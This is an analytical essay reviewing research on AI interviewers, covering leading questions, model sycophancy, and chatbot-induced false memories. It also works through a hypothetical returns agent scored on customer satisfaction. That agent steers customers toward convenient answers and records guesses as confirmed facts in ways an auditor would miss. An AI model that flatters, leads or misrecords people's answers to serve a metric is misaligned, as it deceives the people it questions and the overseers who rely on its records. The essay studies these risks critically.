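| 2 | Mildly leading: the question suggests a direction, but the reply shows no sign of compliance |
| 3 to 5 | Clean, to increasing degrees |

The top three levels were hard to tell apart, so the researchers merged them, making the maximum score 3. SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973. A mildly leading question loses one point and a strongly leading one loses two, so the grader must have rated at most about 4 per cent of SparkMe's questions and 3 per cent of MimiTalk's as leading. It gave the lowest score to only two questions from SparkMe and three from MimiTalk.

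This may be very good behaviour, but a question can only get the lowest score if the reply suggests that it worked, so a blatant attempt to lead someone who resists counts as mild. The grader's choice of the worst questions is also odd. One of MimiTalk's does presuppose that a chatbot recently helped the person out of a technical difficulty. But one of SparkMe's offers both sides, asking whether AI has made the person's expertise more valuable or reduced the need for some skills. Either the interviews contained nothing worse, or the grader missed it.

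Human readers were somewhat less impressed. Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced each one, and rated how well the questions avoided leading the participant. On their scale, 5 means no meaningful leading, 4 means rare borderline wording and 3 means occasional mildly leading questions. MimiTalk averaged 4.20 and SparkMe 3.75, a difference that could be due to chance. In their comments, evaluators described MimiTalk's questions as shorter and more neutral, and some of SparkMe's as "highly framed".

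In one of SparkMe's tests, a language model playing a legal professional said that an AI's mistakes sometimes exposed gaps in their own thinking. SparkMe plans its questions by simulating how the interview might continue, and in one of those simulations the professional talked of using AI to "stress-test" their assumptions. SparkMe then asked the interviewee to think of AI as a "stress test" for their reasoning and to explain how they designed their work around it. The interviewee replied, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning." The researchers present the exchange as a successful discovery of a new theme. The question was also leading, because SparkMe supplied the idea and presupposed that the interviewee acted on it deliberately. The simulated interviewee adopted the phrase, but a person might have objected.

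Unlike MimiTalk, SparkMe is rewarded for finding unforeseen themes. This reward favors finding that people have something interesting to say, though it doesn't favor any particular fact. It could partly explain the difference between 3.75 and 4.20, if that difference is real.

### Compound questions and early closed ones

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how a model interviews people with little guidance. They gave a voice version of GPT-4o a short prompt and an outline, and had it interview 15 students about AI tools. Two researchers sorted its 428 turns into seven types. Bare acknowledgements made up 27.1 per cent of the turns, and students complained about how often it said things like "wow, that's interesting". Only 4.9 per cent asked for an example or more detail about something the student had said. The prompt told the model to ask one question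 at a time, but 28.7 per cent of the turns that contained a question contained at least two. The students frequently answered the first question and forgot the rest.

The coding scheme has no category for leading questions, so these figures don't measure how often the model asked them. But the model followed a simple instruction about wording less than three quarters of the time, and avoiding leading questions takes much more judgement.

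Doctors noticed the same pattern in a newer model. Ismail, Azman and colleagues (2026), in *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, used GPT-5 to write exchanges between doctors and patients, in English and Malay, as training material for medical students. Specialists in nine fields reviewed 59,184 exchanges and gave the doctors' questions an average of 4.52 out of 5, but in written comments they objected to questions that listed too many symptoms at once and to closed questions that came too early. "Ask general first," one of them wrote. Another wanted the model to ask whether the patient had any other problems before going through a list of symptoms.

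An early closed question puts the doctor's idea of the problem before the patient's, even when it isn't leading. A patient who is first asked "Do you have chest pain?" may spend the consultation discussing their chest and never mention the dizziness that worried them. The high average doesn't rule this out, because the specialists gave each question a single score for relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity and naturalness, so a question could suggest an answer and still score well. Ismail and colleagues don't report how common the complaints were. GPT-5 also wrote the patients' replies, so we don't know whether real patients would have gone along with the questions.

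The October 2026 study by Guven and colleagues has the best design for comparing AI and human interviewers, because it assigned people at random and gave both kinds of interviewer the same instructions. But the researchers coded only the answers, not the wording of the questions. In a sample of 395, answers to the AI were about as specific as answers to the human interviewers (3.6 against 3.8 out of 5) and equally relevant (4.9 for both). The study also used a small, old model, OpenHermes 2.5, which has 7 billion parameters and builds on a model from 2023. It wrote only the follow-ups to questions the researchers had prepared.

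A screenshot in the same paper shows why coding the questions would have been worthwhile. A participant, asked how old they were when they first thought about the green transition, replies "Hmmmm, I think I was about 20 years old." The interviewer then asks what "specific event or experience at the age of 20" led them to start thinking about it. The participant hadn't mentioned any event, and there may not have been one. The question also turns their rough guess at an age into a fact, yet it would be easy to take for an ordinary, attentive follow-up. Human and AI interviewers used the same chat window, and the caption doesn't identify which of them wrote it.

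The number of questions matters as well as their wording. An interviewer that asks twice as many questions, and leads at the same rate per question, will lead each person twice as often. ChatGPT asked the children half as many questions as the adult interviewers did, while OpenHermes asked each student an average of 31, compared with 14 for the human interviewers. The number depends largely on whoever sets up the interview. Seven of the 20 OpenHermes interviews reached the researchers' limit of 44 questions.

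Participants could press a button to skip a question. Encouragingly, five of them did so a total of 22 times, all in interviews with the AI. Guven and colleagues can't say why. The AI's persistent follow-ups may have bored people, but it may also be easier to refuse a machine than a person. If so, people might also find it easier to tell a machine that it is wrong.

### Why praise matters

Interviewers need some way to keep people talking, and praise seems harmless compared with a suggestive question. Zhang and colleagues distinguish praising what someone has contributed from endorsing a position they haven't settled on. When a student suggested that companies might use AI to simulate work for new employees, the bot replied "Those are great examples", which is praise for the contribution. It then said that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes", an opinion on the interview's subject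 that the student had not expressed.

The bot then asked about possible downsides. The student thought there were many, and the bot said "you're right" and added a consequence for jobs. Within two turns, it had agreed with the student about both the benefits and the drawbacks of AI. It was evidently supporting whatever the student had just said, and adding to it, rather than promoting a position of its own. Another student felt that the bot had "spun its own, I guess, bias".

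Whether praise counts as leading depends on the definition. The 2024 comparison treats judging an answer and suggesting one as separate breaches, while SparkMe defines a question as leading if it evaluates the reply. Recoding the 2024 interviews under SparkMe's definition would count the model's compliments as leading, along with its suggestions, and the contrast between flattering machines and leading humans might well disappear.

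Whether the praise varies with the answer matters more. An agent that says "great, thanks!" to everything doesn't signal a preferred answer. But suppose it says "thanks, that's really helpful" when a customer reports that the phone arrived cracked, and "okay" when a customer isn't sure. The second customer may not notice anything, but the first has learned, without being asked a leading question, that this is the right sort of thing to say, and will be inclined to say more of it.

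None of these studies reports which answers earned praise and which did not. A high rate of praise could therefore be mere politeness, or it could be a steady signal about what to say. (Praise can also affect what people later remember; see "How leading questions and feedback change what people report".)

### Agreeing with "I think so"

A model's tendency to endorse an answer also depends on how the person phrases it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured this in a series of experiments reported in *Ask don't tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements with related content. Some were plain claims, some began "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed the view to "the user".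 They put all 440 questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of those models then graded the replies from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, meaning flattery, excessive agreement and reluctance to disagree.

Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy also rose as the wording became more certain, from plain statements to beliefs to convictions, and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models and GPT-5 the least.

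These models were most sycophantic when responding to statements. An AI interviewer asks the questions, so nearly everything the other person types is a statement, usually about themselves. When the returns agent asks whether the screen was cracked on arrival, the customer might type "yeah, I think so, it was cracked when I opened it". A careful human interviewer would hear "I think" as a sign of doubt, but in the experiments, the models agreed more with a claim when "I believe" was added to it.

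The agent might well reply "How disappointing, to open a new phone and find it already cracked!" and then ask whether the box looked damaged too. The agent has now accepted the customer's guess as fact, and the customer would have to contradict a sympathetic agent to take it back. Nobody instructed the agent to favour that answer. If the customer had typed "I think I might have knocked it", the agent would probably have been just as sympathetic.

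Applying this to interviews is an inference. Dubois and colleagues tested opinions, not memories, and asked for replies of 150 to 200 words, which is much longer than an interviewer's usual turn. They also didn't test anything as hesitant as "I suppose so". Still, GPT-4o's behaviour in the interviews by Zhang and colleagues fits the pattern. GPT-5 was less prone to it, and other newer models may be too.

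In the experiments, telling the model not to be sycophantic reduced the problem, but less than having it turn the user's statement into a question before answering. For the returns agent, that would mean treating "I think it arrived cracked" as "Did it arrive cracked?"

Sycophancy probably comes partly from training on people's ratings, which amplifies it, according to research that Dubois and colleagues cite. So most chat models have a stake, in a loose sense, in being liked. But that doesn't give them a stake in when a screen cracked, because agreeing with users pleases them whatever date they give.

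### Why this cannot predict behaviour under a stake

AI interviewers lead people even when they gain nothing from it. Strongly leading questions seem rare in the one set of interviews where researchers looked for them directly, though the grader may have been lenient. Closed questions, compound questions and indiscriminate praise are much more common, and instructions only partly prevent them. On the whole, the models did about as well as the people they were compared with, who were students with ten minutes of training, adults with none and two research assistants with some. That is a low bar, but perhaps not as low as it sounds, since Sun and colleagues cite studies in which even experienced interviewers of children used fewer open questions than the guidelines recommend.

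Most of these models are also old by late-2026 standards. Results from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and OpenHermes 2.5 are weak evidence about an agent built on GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, which may follow instructions about wording far better. But an agent that follows instructions better won't necessarily steer less, because the instructions usually include the operator's goals too.

More fundamentally, none of these interviews gave the model a reason to prefer one answer. Asking non-leading questions about someone's job therefore doesn't show that a model would do the same if it could gain from leading ones. Most of the interviews were also about opinions and experiences that the researchers couldn't check. Only Sun and colleagues knew what had really happened, so only they could count false details.

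Even with an accurate baseline, an auditor who compared only the total number of leading questions could miss steering. Suppose a returns agent with no stake asks 4 leading questions in every 100, and 2 suggest that the phone arrived cracked while 2 suggest that the customer dropped it. The shop then starts scoring the agent on customer satisfaction. The agent still asks 4 leading questions in every 100, but now all 4 suggest that the phone arrived cracked. To notice this steering, the auditor would have to record which answer each question favoured.

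## How leading questions and feedback change what people report

A leading question puts a false claim on record only if someone agrees to it. When the returns agent asks "So it arrived cracked, didn't it?", a customer who remembers dropping the phone can say no, but some will say yes. Psychologists have studied why for more than fifty years, mostly with crime witnesses and suspects in mind.

### Why people agree

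According to the best-known explanation, a model by the psychologists Gudjonsson and Clark, a person accepts a false suggestion only if they are uncertain of the answer, trust the interviewer and expect to be able to answer. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* summarises the model.

A customer may notice a crack three days after their phone arrived and have no idea how it got there. They have no reason to think the shop's agent is trying to trick them. They feel they ought to know when their own phone cracked, and "I don't know" might sound careless or even dishonest. The agent's question lets them avoid saying so, because it contains a plausible answer that the agent seems to have some grounds for.

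The suggestion should fail if any one of these conditions is missing. A customer who saw the phone hit the floor isn't uncertain, one who suspects the shop of looking for excuses doesn't trust the agent, and one who thinks nobody could know when a hairline crack began will readily say "no idea".

Even when all three conditions hold, people can answer "I don't know", which Gudjonsson and Clark class as resisting the suggestion. AI may make that reply less common. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that access to AI advice cut the share of people willing to say "I don't know" from 44 to 3 per cent, while accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent. The people in that study weren't answering questions about their own lives, but the result may also apply to interviews because a leading question is a sort of advice about what to say.

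An interviewer can influence all three conditions in a single chat. "Our records show no damage on delivery" makes the customer less certain, sympathy builds trust, and "you'd have noticed when you unpacked it" implies that the customer ought to know. "It's fine if you're not sure" reduces the pressure to know.

### How the Gudjonsson scale works

Researchers usually measure suggestibility with the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale. It comes in two versions, which differ in the story and the questions about it. One story is about a woman who is robbed of her handbag on holiday in Spain, and the other is about a couple who save a neighbour's boy from a bicycle accident. The test has four steps:

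1. The tester reads the story aloud and asks the person to repeat everything they can remember.
2. About 50 minutes later, the tester asks 20 questions about the story, 15 of them leading.
3. The tester says that the person has made some mistakes and should try to be more accurate.
4. The tester asks the same 20 questions again.

*Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives some of the leading questions. One is "Did the boy's bicycle get damaged when it fell to the ground?" Another, "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?", sounds neutral but leaves out "neither" as an option.

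*Yield* is the number of leading questions whose content the person accepts. Testers count it once before the criticism and once after. *Shift* is the number of answers the person changes after the criticism. The usual total adds the first yield score to the shift score. As *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* explains, testers criticise everyone for making mistakes, even people who got everything right. Shift therefore measures how far someone gives way under pressure, and it goes up even when the person corrects a mistake.

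A returns agent can cause customers to yield to leading questions or shift their answers after feedback. A customer who answers "yes, I suppose so" to "It must have taken a knock at some point, then?" has yielded. Another customer might say that the phone arrived cracked, then shift by backing down when the agent replies, "Are you sure? The courier didn't report any damage." An auditor who counted only leading questions would miss the second exchange, because "Are you sure?" doesn't suggest a specific answer.

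Some researchers ask the person to recall the story again a week later and check whether the new account includes any of the false suggestions. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to* calls this delayed suggestibility. The second test matters because a person can go along with a suggestion in the interview and then forget it, or reject it and later remember it as true.

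### Going along, guessing and remembering

Suppose three customers who dropped their phones all tell the agent that the phones arrived cracked. One knows this is false but wants to end the chat. Another has forgotten the fall, assumes the agent knows something about the delivery, and guesses. The third has started to picture the phone coming out of the box with a cracked screen, and now sincerely remembers it that way.

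The agent would record the same answer for all three customers, but a second interview would probably show how they differ. If a neutral person conducted it and rewarded accuracy, the first customer would have a reason to tell the truth and the second might admit to being unsure, but the third would repeat the false answer in good faith. Asking again can therefore correct answers given out of compliance and some guesses, but it can't do much about a changed memory.

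Guessing an answer from the wording of a question can be reasonable. People who ask questions seldom mention things that never happened, so the wording is usually decent evidence about the facts. An interviewer with a stake in the answer takes advantage of this habit.

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, tested whether the wording of a question changes only the answer or also the memory. In their first experiment, 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents and estimated how fast the cars were going, and the researchers varied one verb in the question. The average estimate was 31.8 miles per hour when the cars "contacted" each other, 34.0 when they "hit", 38.1 when they "bumped", 39.3 when they "collided" and 40.8 when they "smashed". The true speeds made much less difference. In the four films with known speeds, the cars crashed at 20,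 30, 40 and 40 miles per hour, and the average estimates were between 36 and 40.

A student unsure whether the cars were going 30 or 40 miles per hour might choose based on the verb in the question, with no change to the memory. So in a second experiment, 150 students watched a film containing a four-second crash. Fifty were then asked about speed with the verb "smashed", 50 were asked with "hit", and 50 were not asked about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, they were all asked, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none.

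| Question about speed | Said they saw broken glass | Said they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Smashed into each other" | 16 | 34 |
| "Hit each other" | 7 | 43 |
| None | 6 | 44 |

The speed question never mentioned glass, so the students couldn't have been repeating its content. They may have reasoned that a fast crash probably breaks something, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because among students who gave similar speed estimates, those who had read "smashed" were still about 12 percentage points more likely to report glass. Loftus and Palmer proposed that people merge what they saw with what they learn afterwards and can no longer tell the two apart.

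This is an early example of the *misinformation effect*, in which false information someone receives after an event distorts their report of it. For the returns agent, this means one presupposition could produce several convenient facts. A customer who answers "How badly did the courier damage it?" might later report a dented box that nobody had mentioned. But two thirds of the students who read "smashed" correctly said there was no glass, and 12 per cent of those who were not asked about speed said there was some.

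Psychologists still disagree about how much of the effect reflects a change in memory. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, had people watch a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto and later read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. When the statements named the wrong traffic sign, fewer people picked the right one from a choice of two. The researchers then repeated the experiment with four options and had people bet points on their answers, so that anyone who gave a wrong answer just to please the researchers would risk losing points. The effect shrank but did not disappear. Evidently, some misled people say what they think the questioner wants to hear, while others believe the false detail.

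### The robbery experiment

The main evidence on AI interviewers is a 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan, Loftus and colleagues, most of them at MIT. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 200 people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop, then played Pac-Man for the same length of time to create a delay before the next stage. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

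Three of the groups answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Others included misleading details about a tattoo, a backpack and a brown hoodie. After another short break, everyone filled in a questionnaire, rating items such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side about one of the five misleading details as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 people filled in the questionnaire again.

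| Group | Before the questionnaire | False memories, same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 25 questions on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | The same questions, one at a time | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | The same questions, with feedback on each answer | 36.4% | 36.8% |

GPT-4 wrote the generative chatbot's feedback. The researchers told it to say that an answer was in line with the evidence if the person had answered correctly or had given the false answer to a misleading question. It often added detail. When one person said yes to the camera question, the chatbot confirmed that the camera was there, said it had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail.

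The chatbot pushed back on people who resisted. When one person wrote "I'm not sure there was a robber with a tattoo", it replied that this did not match "the records we have", and politely added that the tattoo might have been hard to notice. The person later reported having seen a tattoo. This is the negative feedback of the Gudjonsson scale, in a kinder tone. Because the chatbot both rewarded people for yielding and pressed them to shift their answers, the experiment can't show which had more effect.

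### What the experiment proves

The most informative comparison is between the two chatbots, because they differed only in feedback. Feedback raised the share of false memories from 26.8 to 36.4 per cent, a narrow but statistically significant result (p = 0.04). The difference between the survey and the scripted chatbot could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59), even though the researchers had introduced the chatbot as a police AI. So reacting to people's answers apparently makes leading questions more likely to produce false memories, but there is no good evidence here that asking them in a chat window rather than on a form does.

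These figures provide a rough check on the invented phone shop example, in which a leading question raised false confirmations by 25 points, from 5 to 30 per cent. In the experiment, misleading questions alone added 11 points over the control group on a form and 16 in the scripted chat, while questions and feedback together added 26. The example therefore probably overstated the effect of a single leading question, but was about right for an agent that also welcomes the convenient answer and queries the inconvenient one.

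After a week, false memories in the chatbot groups had stayed level, and Chan and colleagues suggest that these memories may be more stable. But false memories had increased in the two groups without a chatbot, and the gap between the generative chatbot and control groups had shrunk from 26 points to 16. The generative chatbot group still had significantly more false memories than the control group, but the differences between the generative chatbot and the other two methods were no longer statistically significant.

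False memories nearly doubled in the control group, even though nobody had tried to mislead it. One possible reason is that everyone had answered questions on the first day about a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. A week later, some people may have remembered that a tattoo had come up but not where. If so, testing for false memories can create them, and anyone who audits an AI interviewer by questioning people twice will have the same problem.

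The finding on confidence is also weaker than it sounds, because the average score rises when more people have false memories, even if nobody is more certain. The researchers report that people in the generative chatbot group were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. They scored confidence from 0 to 3, and any answer that counted as a false memory earned at least 1. The control group's average of 0.475 is therefore possible only if it includes zeros for people who had no false memories.

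The design can't fully separate memory from guessing, either. People gave their final answers on a questionnaire, not to the chatbot, which should have reduced the temptation to please it. But someone who had just heard a police AI mention "the records we have" might well have concluded that there was a tattoo. Having people bet points, as Wiechert and colleagues did, would have helped show whether they believed their answers or were just being polite.

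The experiment supports only the claim that an AI can lead people, because the researchers wrote the misleading questions and instructed the model to confirm false answers. It also leaves open whether the praise that models give unprompted has the same effect as telling people their answer is "in line with the evidence", since a phrase like "That's really insightful" flatters the person without confirming the fact.

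### A third of the answers or a third of the people

The 36.4 per cent is a share of answers. People in the generative chatbot group gave false answers about an average of 1.82 of the five misleading details, or 36.4 per cent. The paper's abstract correctly refers to responses, but elsewhere the paper says that 36.4 per cent of users were misled. Flam repeats the mistake in a Bloomberg column, *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it*, which says that about a third of the participants who were asked misleading questions recalled that the robbers came by car.

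The true share of people must be much higher than a third. The standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from the average, was 1.24 false memories. If only a third of the group had been misled, and on nearly everything, it would have been about twice as large. For any group with this average and this spread, the share of people with at least one false memory has to be at least

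1.82² / (1.82² + 1.24²) = 68%.

In the control group, which had answered no questions, the same calculation gives a minimum of 27 per cent, and the average of 0.54 false memories per person gives a maximum of 54 per cent. By comparison, at least two thirds of the people who talked to the generative chatbot reported something false that the misleading questions had suggested.

The purpose of the interview determines which figure matters. If a refund depends on one fact, the shop should care about the rate per question. A witness statement or a medical history contains dozens of facts, so even a low rate per question could leave most of these records with at least one error.

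### Later experiments, and an old one in the news

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the robbery experiment. The closest study is *Slip Through the Chat*, by much the same team (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the fullest public account of its procedure. Each of the 180 participants read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, and the researchers then divided them into five equal groups. One group did nothing further. Two groups read an AI summary, which was either honest or misleading, and two discussed the article with GPT-4o, which was either honest or mixed false points in with true ones. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article. Five of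 those points were false, and people could answer "unsure".

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false points and the fewest true ones. They were also less confident than people in the honest groups about the points they remembered correctly, whereas in the robbery experiment, confidence in true memories was about the same in every group. The misleading summary had a smaller effect. According to the paper's abstract, it increased false memories, but by Hedrih's account the increase was too small to rule out chance. Other research has found large effects from misleading AI summaries of a video (see "How a doubtful answer becomes a recorded fact").

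Conversation with the chatbot had a stronger effect than a written summary, which is consistent with the robbery experiment. But this chatbot was discussing an article rather than interviewing people, and they had good reason to think it knew the article better than they did.

In October 2026, several news sites reported that MIT researchers had found AI distorting human memory. The reports are probably not new evidence, because the study they describe matches an experiment the MIT team first released two years earlier in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok, 2024). *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence* (Leong, 2026) describes people who looked at photographs, took a short break and then saw either the originals again or versions altered by AI. A Chinese report based on the same Washington Post story, *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件*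 (IT之家, 2026), adds that there were 24 photographs and 200 participants.

In that experiment, AI-generated videos of AI-edited images had the largest effect, roughly doubling the number of false memories compared with the unedited pictures, according to the MIT Media Lab. This supports the general point that people absorb false details from AI material. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it* notes that this happens even when people know that AI made it. But the experiment had no interviewer, so it adds no evidence about leading questions or feedback.

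### Would a human interviewer do worse?

The robbery experiment had no human interviewer, so it can't show that AI misleads people more than a police officer would when asking the same questions and giving the same feedback. Older research on robots has had mixed results on this question.

In *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers* (2013), Bethel, Eakin and colleagues showed 101 people a slideshow of a crime. Either a person or a small humanoid robot called NAO then interviewed them and fed them false information, which misled the people interviewed by a human but not those interviewed by the robot. In Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, Bethel called the result "a very big surprise", because the scripts were identical and the team had told the human interviewers to be as robotic as possible. Bilge Mutlu, who studies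 human-computer interaction, suggested that people don't pick up behavioural cues from robots as they do from other people, simply because robots are unfamiliar.

*Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers* (Buchanan, 2017), a student thesis from the same university, reached a similar conclusion with children. The human interviewer gave more affirmation and encouragement than the robot did and brought more prior knowledge into the interview, against the rules. Misleading information affected the children less when the robot interviewed them. But Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a robot that gave people false information before a memory test influenced them about as much as a human did. How a robot looks may not matter much. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people read a misleading witness statement that supposedly came from a humanlike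 robot, a mechanical one or a mixture of the two, and all three misled them equally.

If robots protected witnesses by being stiff and unresponsive, modern chatbots don't offer that protection, because they affirm, encourage and bring in their own knowledge, much as the human interviewer in Buchanan's thesis did. Mutlu's explanation also applies less now that many people talk to chatbots every day. The 2013 result is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to AI interviewers today, though it fits the idea that the danger comes from the social side of an interview.

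Recent comparisons of human and AI interviewers don't show whether leading questions and feedback affect people differently when they come from an AI. Guven and colleagues studied the quality of ordinary answers. They also told people which kind of interviewer they had, and acknowledge that this alone could have changed how much people disclosed or how hard they tried. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026) announces two experiments in which language models and people interviewed children about a staged event. In the first, the children talked more and gave more detail to the AI. The researchers were interested in rapport and in how each interviewer worded its questions. A fair test would have people and models ask the same misleading questions and give the same feedback, but no such test seems to exist.

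A chatbot can also help people remember. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, had a chatbot ask witnesses a short series of questions soon after an event, and the witnesses remembered more in a later interview with a person. Recalling an event strengthens the memory of it. This helps when the questions are neutral, but it could also reinforce a false account if leading questions get a customer to describe a delivery accident that never happened.

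### Who is more susceptible

There is little evidence about which people an AI interviewer is most likely to mislead. Chan and colleagues found that people with less experience of chatbots had more false memories, as did people with more experience of AI in general and people with more interest in crime investigations. They suggest that someone may know a lot about AI without having learned to distrust a chatbot.

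That is possible, but the analysis tested 17 coefficients, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance. After a standard correction, the two findings about experience would remain significant, but the one about interest in crime would not. Experience with AI and experience with chatbots are also presumably correlated, and estimates for two overlapping traits can easily have opposite signs, so another sample might not reproduce the two findings about experience.

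Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that age, gender and education would affect how susceptible people were to the chatbots. None of the three made a significant difference, but the researchers counted the prediction as supported because other traits did. They also published no test of whether any trait mattered more with one kind of interviewer than with another, so the results show who had more false memories, which isn't quite the same as showing whom the chatbot misled.

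People who rated the AI as more trustworthy did not have significantly more false memories, even though trust is one of the three conditions in the Gudjonsson and Clark model. The ratings may have come too late, since people gave them after the test, or the sample of 200 may have been too small to detect an effect. Or people may not need to trust an interviewer much before they take its questions at face value.

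In the photograph experiment, younger people were somewhat more susceptible, and education again made no difference. Research with human interviewers has covered many more traits. *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* lists intelligence, memory, anxiety, self-esteem and the wish to make a good impression among the traits psychologists have linked to suggestibility. The findings on intelligence mostly agree, and the effect is modest.

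For the returns agent, a customer's uncertainty is probably a better guide to their suggestibility than any of these traits. The same person may be hard to sway about what they paid for the phone but very suggestible about which day they first saw the crack. The agent can also detect uncertainty from replies such as "I think" and "maybe", whereas it has no information about the customer's self-esteem.

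### From a stranger's crime to one's own life

Most of this research is about events that happened to other people. Participants in the robbery experiment watched a silent video of strangers once and had no reason to care whether one of the people in it had a tattoo. AI interviewers, however, mostly ask people about their own work, health and purchases.

People can be hard to fool about themselves. In an experiment described in *Self-delivered misinformation*, people filled in a questionnaire about their past rule-breaking, and researchers then secretly altered some of the answers. Participants missed only about 10 per cent of the alterations.

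Whole events are also difficult to implant. In 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell falsely told 24 adults that they had once been lost in a shopping mall as small children, and a quarter of them appeared to remember it at least partly. In a 2023 repeat, 43 of 123 people (35 per cent) did. The psychologists Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin read the transcripts of the repeat and reported their findings in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*. Half of the 43 were describing a time they had really been lost, or a similar real experience, and many were very unsure about the suggested details. Andrews and Brewin concluded that only five people could reasonably be said to have a false memory. When the researchers who ran the repeat simply asked participants whether they remembered the event, 14 per cent said yes.

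The dispute is about entire events, though, and a convenient fact is more often a detail of something that really happened. The customer owns a phone with a cracked screen, and the agent needs only a different date or cause for the damage. Laboratory evidence that people can be misled about details is stronger than the evidence that they can be led to remember entire events that never happened. People also pay little attention to many such details at the time. Hardly anyone inspects a new phone for hairline cracks, and few patients could say exactly how many headaches they had last month.

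*Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory* (Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout, 2013) describes the best test outside the laboratory. About two months after Dutch soldiers returned from Afghanistan, researchers interviewed them about stressful events there. At the end, the interviewer briefly described a harmless missile attack on their base on New Year's Eve, including the sound of the explosion and the gravel it threw up, and asked whether they had experienced it. The attack never happened, and 213 soldiers said they had not experienced it. Seven months later, 55 of them (26 per cent) ticked it on a list of events as something that had happened to them.

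Soldiers with lower scores on a reasoning test were more likely to do this, as were soldiers who had been through many stressful events and were still tense and easily startled after their return. The researchers had no comparison group that never heard of the attack. Over the same period, the share of soldiers reporting genuine items on the list also rose, by an average of 10 per cent, so some of the 26 per cent may reflect a general increase in saying yes. The result also depends on a single questionnaire item, and some soldiers may have misread it or thought of another attack.

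Only eight soldiers, about 4 per cent of those the researchers followed up, agreed during the interview that the attack had happened. Seven months later, 26 per cent of the rest did. When an agent asks one question and records the reply at once, as in a refund chat, the lower figure is more relevant, and it is reassuring. But patients, witnesses and long-term survey respondents answer questions about the same events repeatedly. They may firmly reject a suggestion in one interview and then report it as a memory in a later one, even if that interviewer's questions are neutral.

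## How a doubtful answer becomes a recorded fact

A customer can resist every leading question and still have a false statement on file, because the agent also writes the record. Suppose the returns agent asks whether the screen was cracked on arrival, and the customer replies, "It might have been cracked, I'm not sure." This honest answer would do no harm if the shop kept it word for word, but a refund form has no box for it. The agent condenses the chat into a summary, shortens the summary to a case note, and fills in the form from the note.

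| Stage | Wording | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's reply | "It might have been cracked, I'm not sure" | Nothing yet |
| Summary of the chat | "Customer thinks screen may have been cracked on arrival" | The agent's question, and the fact that the agent brought up the arrival |
| Case note | "Customer confirms damage on arrival" | The customer's doubt |
| Refund form | "Damaged on arrival: yes" | The customer |

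Each line is an acceptable summary of the one above it, at least for someone in a hurry, but by the last line a guess about the past is recorded as a property of the phone.

An agent with a stake in the answer could steer the outcome when it writes the record, without asking any leading questions. If the shop scores the agent on customer satisfaction, the agent could write "customer confirms damage on arrival", which gets the customer a refund. If the shop scores it on refund costs, the agent could write "customer unable to confirm damage on arrival", which is true of the same reply and would probably get the claim denied. An auditor who read only the agent's questions would find nothing wrong in either case. It is not known whether models choose their wording for this reason. In the experiments below, the model that wrote the record had no stake in it, so the results show how records go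 wrong without that incentive.

### What the losses cost

Some more invented numbers show why the doubt matters. Suppose 300 customers tell the agent firmly that their phone arrived cracked, and 95 per cent of them are right. Another 100 say that it might have, and half of them are right. If the notes keep the two groups apart, the shop can refund the first and ask the second for a photograph. If all 400 notes read "customer confirms damage on arrival", about 84 per cent of them are true, but 50 of the 65 false ones come from customers who said they weren't sure, and nobody working from the notes can tell which customers those were.

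Leaving the question out of the case note does similar damage, because a reader can't tell a "yes" to a neutral question from a less reliable "yes" to a leading one.

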